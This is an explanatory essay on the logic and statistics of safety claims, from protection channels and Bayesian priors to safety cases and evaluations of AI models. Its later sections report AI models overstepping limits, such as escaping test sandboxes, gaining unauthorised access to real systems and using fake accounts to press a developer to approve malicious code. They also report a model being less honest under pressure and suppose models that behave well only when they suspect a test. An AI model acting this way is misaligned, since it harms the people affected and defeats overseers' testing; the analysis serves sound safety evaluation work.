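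Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the developers understood the requirements, in which case *f* is 0.0001 and *q* is 0.001. If they misunderstood them, *f* is 0.01 and the simple channel is certainly imperfect. The assessor's average value is about 0.0002 for *f* and 0.011 for *q*, and multiplying these averages gives about two in a million. The correct calculation multiplies *f* and *q* within each case before averaging:

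$$0.99 \times 0.0001 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0001$$

The correct limit is about 46 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance of a misunderstanding.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that the two channels share a fault, and assuming that the system always fails if they do. The limit then becomes roughly *C* + *f* × *q*. They think *C* could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷ for a system like this, but they recommend 10⁻⁵ to also cover any remaining connection between the assessor's beliefs. British nuclear guidance similarly restricts how low a probability of common faults anyone may claim. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the one in ten million from the two channels adds little, and the limit on the system's failure probability is about one in 100,000.

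In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier had a fault that blocked its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what counts as a healthy computer, and that mistake disabled both the pumps and the backup alarm. Littlewood and Rushby describe this as essentially a common fault.

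Littlewood and Povyakalo found another way to handle connected beliefs, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that *f* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that *q* is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, so the chance that at least one belief is wrong is at most 15 per cent, however the beliefs are connected. The assessor can therefore be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This leaves open how bad the system might be in the other 15 per cent of cases.

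Choosing a value for *q* is also hard. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of faults after long use. They add that even a long history cannot distinguish a system without faults from one whose faults very rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a carefully verified channel, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

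### Whether passed tests can support "never"

Testing can raise the probability of perfection only if the assessor starts with a probability above zero. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies this starting probability, called the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the tests show. Popper thought testing could not make a universal law more probable, because the probability of such a law is always zero. A law covers infinitely many cases, and if each new case has some fixed chance of breaking it, the chance that none of them does is zero. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, instead gave simple laws a positive probability before any test.

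Suppose an assessor considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely and gives no extra weight to exactly 0. After the robot passes 1,000 trials, the assessor should give it about a 50 per cent chance of passing the next 1,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of passing the next million. The chance that it will pass every future trial is still zero, as Popper would have expected.

Now suppose, following Jeffreys, that the assessor starts with a 10 per cent probability that the robot is perfect. After 1,000 passes,

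$$P(\text{perfect} \mid 1{,}000\ \text{passes}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,L}$$

where *L* is the probability that an imperfect robot passes all 1,000 trials. Its value depends on how the assessor spreads the other 90 per cent.

If the assessor spreads it evenly over all failure probabilities, *L* is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^{1000}\,dp = \frac{1}{1001}$$

and the probability of perfection rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent. Most of the imperfect robots that this assessor had in mind fail so often that they would almost certainly have failed during the test.

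If the assessor instead believes that any imperfect robot fails once in a million trials, *L* is about 0.999. The probability of perfection stays at about 10 per cent, because imperfect robots pass the test almost as reliably as perfect ones. Reaching 99 per cent would take about 6.8 million passes.

The two assessors started with the same probability of perfection and watched the same test. They disagree only about how often imperfect robots fail, and few people have good evidence about that. For any fixed prior that gives perfection a nonzero probability, enough passes will bring that probability close to 1, but the number needed can be a thousand or many millions.

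### Using the worst prior an assessor can defend

Bayesian calculations normally need a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates. An assessor can usually justify only a small part of this prior, such as a 90 per cent probability that a well-verified program is perfect, and fills in the rest with a convenient curve. When the data contain few or no failures, that curve can largely determine the answer.

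In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the claim the least support. Suppose the claim is that the robot fails on at most one obstacle in 1,000, and the assessor can defend only a 10 per cent probability that the robot is perfect. The worst prior puts the other 90 per cent on a failure rate just above 0.001, because robots with that rate are the most likely to pass the test among those that violate the claim. Reaching 95 per cent confidence then takes 5,140 passes, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. If the assessor can defend a 90 per cent probability of perfection, 747 passes are enough.

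For the claim that the robot *never* fails, the worst prior puts the rest of the probability on failure rates just above zero. A robot with such a low failure rate would pass practically any test, so passing does not raise the probability of perfection. To raise it, the assessor needs a reason to exclude very small nonzero failure rates. Suppose an engineer can show from the code that any fault would cause a failure on at least one obstacle in 10,000. About 68,000 passes would then raise the probability of perfection from 10 to 99 per cent, which neither the code analysis nor the test could do alone.

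Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. They considered a company that is 90 per cent confident, before any road tests, that its cars have a fatality rate at least a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Such confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The company would need to drive 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in RAND's analysis. If it started with only 10 per cent confidence, it would need 476 million miles. No number of fatality-free miles would justify claiming that the cars are *more* than a hundred times safer, because the company's starting beliefs allow for cars that only just reach that target.

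A single death changes the result a lot. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the company with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles with one death. An assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. With a death, the worst prior is one under which a car that meets the target would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that these cars don't meet it.

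The method can also take an older version's record into account. Suppose the old software has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the company is 99 per cent confident that its update is no worse. It needs only 19 million miles with the new version. If it is only 80 per cent confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed with no earlier record. The figure can be higher because the company's 90 per cent confidence in meeting the target was about the old version only.

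These savings depend on the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to justify enough starting confidence for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

### When a cautious calculation is too optimistic

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of data and statistical model. Using it for something else can produce false confidence. Suppose the assessor who gives the robot a 10 per cent chance of perfection uses the worst prior for "fails at most once in 1,000" to assess "never fails". After 10,000 passes, the probability of perfection comes out at 99.96 per cent, whereas the worst prior for "never fails" would leave it at 10 per cent.

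Missing details in the data can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some records show which of these happened, while others show only that the monitor failed.

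In their example, an assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets a very strict target for its total error rate. The monitor makes enough correct decisions to bring the assessor to 95 per cent confidence in a slightly looser limit, then fails once. If the records don't show the type of failure, a long enough run of further correct decisions will always restore the lost confidence, but if they show that it was a missed danger, the assessor may never regain it. This is because the assessor's beliefs about the *total* error rate allow for the possibility that good monitors never miss a danger and err only by intervening needlessly. If so, one missed danger proves that this monitor isn't a good one.

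Confidence can recover after a failure if the assessor has evidence that even good monitors sometimes make both kinds of error. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure of known type, recovery takes roughly another 10 trillion correct decisions, about a thousand times as many as when the records omit the type of failure. A calculation that looks cautious is therefore far too optimistic when it uses these coarse records. With no failures, both kinds of record give the same answer.

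When an assessor has only coarse records, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that the records allow, and using the lowest result. Their figures are illustrations and don't translate into accidents per mile. Salako and Muhammad also assume that someone has labelled each decision correctly, which can be difficult because, if the monitor made the car brake, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't.

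The same study also considers decisions that may not be independent. In one example, as the run of correct decisions grows, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. This can happen because a very long run without failures may only mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations could themselves contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of harm *if its argument is sound*. The overall probability also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed:

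$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})$$

Suppose an assessor calculates that two protection channels both fail on one demand in ten million. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because both channels rely on a sensor that nobody noticed they shared. If it is flawed, the system fails on one demand in 100. The probability of failure is then

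$$0.999 \times 10^{-7} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-5}$$

The second term is about a hundred times larger than the first. Making each channel ten times better would therefore reduce the total by only about 1 per cent, so the engineers would do better to look for shared sensors.

For a proved universal claim, the first term is zero, because no harm occurs if the proof, its assumptions and its model are all sound. The whole probability of harm comes from the possibility that one of them isn't. This has the same form as Littlewood and Rushby's equation for an imperfect system. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the probability that a system is imperfect is at most the probability that the argument for its perfection is flawed.

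Ord and colleagues use evidence such as retracted papers and hospital dosing errors to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One study of biomedical papers found that journals retract about 6 in 100,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious mistakes, because many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts probably calculate more carefully, so Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

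Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth by producing "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A study of the collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the probability below two in a billion per year. Its argument has about 30 steps, and even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

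*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme figure. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the risk that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. No human argument is reliable enough for that number to be the actual probability of disaster.

A flaw in a risk calculation can mean that the risk is lower than calculated, as it did at Brookhaven. Ord and colleagues argue that this could just as well happen with an ordinary risk, but that a calculated risk of one in a billion can be only slightly too high, while it could be far too low.

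Further arguments can strengthen the case that something is safe, even though any one of them might be flawed. If two independent arguments for safety each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings used three arguments about black holes, and the later ones matter only if the earlier ones fail. As with two protection channels, the benefit is smaller if the arguments share an assumption.

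### Whether such numbers mean anything

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely harm is if the argument is flawed. Critics say much the same about every number in such calculations, including the probability of perfection. "99 per cent" looks more scientific than "fairly sure", but an assessor who writes it may have no more evidence.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve methods for calculating how much confidence a safety case justifies. For most of them, the inventors' only evidence was a worked example with a plausible result. Researchers had tested one method on 31 master's students and asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of another. Graydon and Holloway found an implausible result for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no worked example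 that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce.

Some methods average the confidence in separate claims, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose a safety case for the robot covers 20 hazards. The assessor is 99 per cent confident that the engineers have dealt with 19 of them and is certain that they have done nothing about the other, falls down the stairs. The average is still 94 per cent, although nothing prevents the robot from falling. Another method lowered confidence in safety only from about 90 to 86 per cent when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list was cut from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent. Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

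Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that assessors should check the logic before calculating anything. An argument with an unsupported claim about the stairs fails that check, so nobody calculates its average. They also multiply the confidence in the hazards by the confidence that the list is complete, which gives 0.009 per cent instead of 86 in the second example. They conclude that their method is not open to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which is a good reason to prefer it to the others. But they don't offer a record of correct predictions, which would be stronger evidence than avoiding known mistakes.

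Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead people as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather.

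*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint about missing data by arguing that people often have to choose before good data exist, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The essay argues that rough probabilities based on expert judgement are the only option in such cases.

Rough probabilities can be enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. For the two protection channels, suppose experts agree only that the chance of a flawed argument is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and that a flawed argument would mean a failure probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The total failure probability is then between two in ten million and one in 1,000. A regulator who requires a failure probability of at most one in 100 can accept the system without settling the disagreement, but one who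 requires at most one in a million cannot accept it yet and should ask for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first.

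## Safety claims about AI models

An engineer can read the warehouse robot's braking program line by line. A modern AI model's behaviour comes instead from training a large neural network, mostly on text, and its developers then test the model to find out what it can do. They publish many of the results in a *system card*, a report on a new model's abilities, faults and risks. The claims in these reports have the same logical forms as claims about the robot, but the range of states is much larger because users can type anything and connect the model to tools that its developers have never seen.

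*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims in AI safety cases into three overlapping groups. *Assertion-based* claims are that a system is acceptably safe outright, or that it is at least as safe as another system. *Constrained* claims are that it is safe within stated limits, such as text-only input from authorised employees. *Capability-limited* claims are that it is safe because it cannot do something. Either outside controls prevent it, for example by denying the system an internet connection, or the model lacks the knowledge or refuses.

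These groups reflect different reasons for thinking a system safe. Sorting the claims by what would refute them gives a different list:

| Claim | Logical form | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | Universal | One success |
| The model does no harm when authorised employees use it | Universal within a stated range | One harm within that range |
| The model does X in 3.1% of these scenarios | Rate over a chosen set | A recount, or a rerun with a clearly different rate |
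| The model is no riskier than the previous one | Comparison | Good evidence that its risk is higher |
| The model is below the danger threshold | Comparison with a limit | A result above the limit, if someone has stated the limit |
| Our monitoring found no case of X | Report of a search | Proof that the monitoring did find one |

### "The model cannot do X"

The word "cannot" covers every prompt *p* that a user might type, every set of tools *t* and every kind of further training *f*:

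$$\forall p\ \forall t\ \forall f:\ \neg X(p,t,f)$$

A failed test covers only one combination of the three. Testers may spend a week failing to get a model to break into a computer network, and someone else may succeed a month later with a better prompt or a few days of extra training. If that happens, the claim was already false when the testers made it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case of this type. It includes the claim that a model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks "in any realistic setting", even without safeguards. The word "realistic" can be narrowed, as "foreseen" was narrowed to "a state in which the robot doesn't crash". After an attacker succeeds, the developer can call the setting unrealistic. To prevent this, the developer could list the settings in advance, including the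 attacker's budget, tools and training data.

Claims about controls outside a model are easier to check than claims about the model itself, because an engineer can inspect a network connection more easily than a neural network. Such claims can still be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

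The search for these incidents also illustrates the last row of the table. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained the fourth incident. A claim that there were only three incidents would therefore have been false, even though the first scan had found only three.

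Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first scan. But a search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four known ones, and its designers already knew what those four looked like.

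Anthropic worded a similar claim carefully in September 2026, when it reported that its monitoring of the model Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances" of several serious behaviours, including deliberate underperformance in tests and long-term strategic deception. A hurried reader may take this to mean that Mythos 5.1 never deceives anyone strategically. A later discovery of such deception would contradict that reading, but not Anthropic's sentence. Anthropic also reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). A rate just below that limit would mean almost 10,000 such actions in a hundred million completions.

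### "The model does X in 3.1 per cent of scenarios"

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools, often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5.

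One of these scenarios was enough to refute the claim that Mythos 5.2 *never* uses anything from outside its sandbox. The results do not refute the claim that it does so in 3.1 per cent of these scenarios, and the scenarios in which it did so are part of the evidence for that claim.

The measured rate of sandbox escape depends heavily on which event the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that it separates three events: trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*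 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8 per cent.

A critic who reports "up to a third" and a supporter who reports "under 2 per cent" can therefore both be truthful. The 3.1 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 concerns the use of outside credentials or files and may come from a different set of scenarios, so it isn't directly comparable with either.

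None of these figures is the probability that an agent will misbehave at work. Anthropic chose the scenarios because they were tempting, and it ran the models without the safeguards in its products. Converting 3.1 per cent into a rate for ordinary use requires knowing how often ordinary tasks offer a similar temptation. If one task in 10,000 does, the rate is about three events per million tasks, and if one in 100 does, it is about 310. 杨 reports that Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world probabilities.

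Siren also tests remedies. Explaining the sandbox and its rules to the model reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent, depending on the model. Combining that explanation with a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each action before it runs reduced the misuse rate to 0 per cent for five models and 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

A model with an observed failure rate of 0 per cent could still fail. If it passed 1,700 independent scenarios drawn at random from real use, the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of about 0.18 per cent on its failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. But the scenarios share 26 kinds of sandbox. If the model's behaviour depended only on the kind of sandbox, the test would amount to 26 trials, and the limit would be about 11 per cent. The appropriate limit is probably between the two. O’Rahilly and Kaviani also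 used Siren to tune the automatic check, and a remedy often works better on the scenarios used to tune it than on new ones.

### "No riskier than the previous model"

A comparative claim has the form

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}}$$

where *R* is the risk from each model under the same conditions. One failure by the new model doesn't refute it, since the old model fails too. The refuting evidence is a higher rate on comparable tasks, by more than chance would explain. If the figures for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 came from 1,700 scenarios each, they would represent about 53 and 56 failures, which is too close to show that either model is better. The fall from Mythos 5's 39 per cent, or 663 failures, would be far too large for chance.

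A safety claim also needs to list the harms it covers. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. This finding refutes the claim that Mythos 5.1 is no worse than those models in any respect, even if its total risk went down.

A safety comparison between two AI models can remain true but stop being reassuring. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compared it with Fable 5 and reported no new concerning properties. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk", meaning that it was very unlikely to do serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Eleven days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on its tests of Mythos 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

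Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model in one case used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI ran the tests with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary users of Fable 5. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Opus 5 may have been no riskier than Fable 5, but a reader who had relied on that comparison now had reason to worry about both.

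Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often claim a model is "no worse than" a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. Small increases in risk can also build up over several releases. If testers cannot detect a 10 per cent rise in risk, ten successive models could each be 10 per cent riskier than the one before and still pass the comparison. The last would be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

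Comparing a model with a fixed threshold would avoid this drift if the developer states the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic's judgement may well be right, but unless Anthropic states such a number, no particular result of the exercise would refute it.

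### A trial with 153 novices

Developers also make claims about people who use a model. An important one is that the model gives beginners little help with dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose in advance to use completion of the three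 core tasks as the main outcome. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant.

The result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it also includes success rates from a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. At the top of the interval, about 17 per cent of novices with AI would succeed, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal.

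Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a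 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

A developer who wants to claim that AI gives novices *little* help should decide how much help would matter and show that the whole interval lies below that amount. This trial gives some support to "less than three times" but none to "less than one and a half times". It also refutes the universal claim that no novice could complete these core tasks without AI, because five did, although the researchers had supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work.

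### Where the sampling assumptions are weakest

Like any trials, these tests support a claim about future use only if the system stays the same and the tests resemble real use. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI models than for the robot.

AI models change quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and two new ones came out before the trial ended. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the best models could do. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the model changes. The company would notice through monitoring after release, but at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to such monitoring.

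Some users also search for failures. Pallets aren't placed to make the robot fail, so a random sample of them is a reasonable guide to the robot's future performance. If one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions, a random sample of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no such prompts, and most users will never type one. But someone who wants the instructions can use each refusal as a hint about what to try next, then post the successful prompt online. For everyone who copies it, the failure rate may be close to 100 per cent. The average failure rate for ordinary users therefore gives little information about deliberate misuse.

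The hardest condition to check is that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. A model that suspects a test may act differently. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects one, *a* its failure rate in those runs, and *b* its failure rate in the others. The testers observe

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

If a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs and never misbehaves in those runs, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the others, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. In real use, if the model never suspects a test, the rate is 10 per cent. Running more tests would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10 per cent.

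XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations predict good test results, so those results can't show which is correct. Testers can make scenarios more realistic or look separately at runs in which the model expresses no suspicion, but a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

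### Guaranteed safe AI

A guarantee that covered every output of a model would hold whether or not the model suspected a test. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to obtain such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
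- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

The guarantee can be absolute or probabilistic. Suppose an AI system steers the warehouse robot, and a verifier checks each planned movement before the robot carries it out. If the world model contains only dry floors, the verifier might prove that no approved movement ends in a collision. If the model also allows the floor to be wet at no more than one obstacle in 100,000, the verifier might prove that the probability of a collision is at most one in 100,000 per obstacle, even if the robot hits every obstacle it meets on a wet floor. Neither proof requires anyone to understand the neural network that planned the movement, but someone has to justify the figure for wet floors.

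The main criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats from AI involve things that nobody can model well enough for a proof, such as the effect of a new DNA sequence on the human body. A proof about a simpler model may be valid but irrelevant. Robots raise the same problem of fit between model and world, but they are much easier to model than the human body.

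Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent uncertainty explicitly, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The robot's engineer did something similar by allowing for any obstacle below a certain speed, without predicting what it would be. This reply is convincing for machines with a limited job, but much less so for a chatbot that advises millions of people. A cautious model would have to allow for almost any human reaction, so the verifier would reject almost every answer.

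By late 2026 the verifier had advanced most, as the proofs about 123 software libraries showed. But that project's world model and specification were far simpler than a model of how people respond to advice and a definition of which responses count as harm.

### How much confidence a claim deserves

A decision maker who reads that a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" also needs to know how much confidence to place in that claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence, such as that the model poses no cyber risk, or a weaker claim with more confidence, such as that the probability of damage above some amount is at most 1 per cent.

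Suppose the developer is 70 per cent confident in the strong claim and 95 per cent confident in the weaker one, and serious damage is certain if the claim it relies on is false. The strong claim then limits the probability of serious damage to 30 per cent. The weaker one limits it to

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 per cent. For someone deciding whether to release the model, the weaker claim is more useful here, although it gives no protection against smaller losses.

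Barrett and colleagues based their work on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which assessors check the logic of a safety case before they calculate anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A developer who wants to show that serious damage has a probability of at most 1 per cent has to state that figure in the claim and justify it in the argument. Arguing that damage is impossible, and then expressing 99 per cent confidence in that argument, does not establish the same result.

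Even a small safety argument requires high confidence in each of its parts. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70 per cent if the parts are independent. A case with 100 parts, each at 99.3 per cent, would give about 50 per cent confidence. Separate arguments for the same conclusion could raise confidence in it.

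A figure such as 99.3 per cent also has no clear source. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over one developer's private judgement. But the estimates can be wrong every time, especially if the models learned the same mistake from similar text. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to obtain credible numbers and thought much of the benefit came from the doubts people uncovered while trying.

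Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a more basic criticism from safety engineering. They argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one step in showing that they are safe. AI developers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training, with a list of hazards and a record of what the developers did about each one, and to continue until the model is retired.

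They also criticise the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues used because it gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim that the model "poses no risk" of novel cyberattacks. An argument is needed because no set of failed attacks implies that every attack would fail. A better confidence score for the evidence would not replace that argument.

The criticism is fair, but the remedy may be harder to apply to AI models than to engines. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike. According to 杨, Anthropic does not fully know why its newer models misuse outside resources less often in Siren. It thinks training on examples of respecting boundaries may have helped, along with other factors it has not yet identified. A record of that training belongs in the safety case, but developers will still need to test whether it worked until they can explain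 how training changes a model's behaviour.
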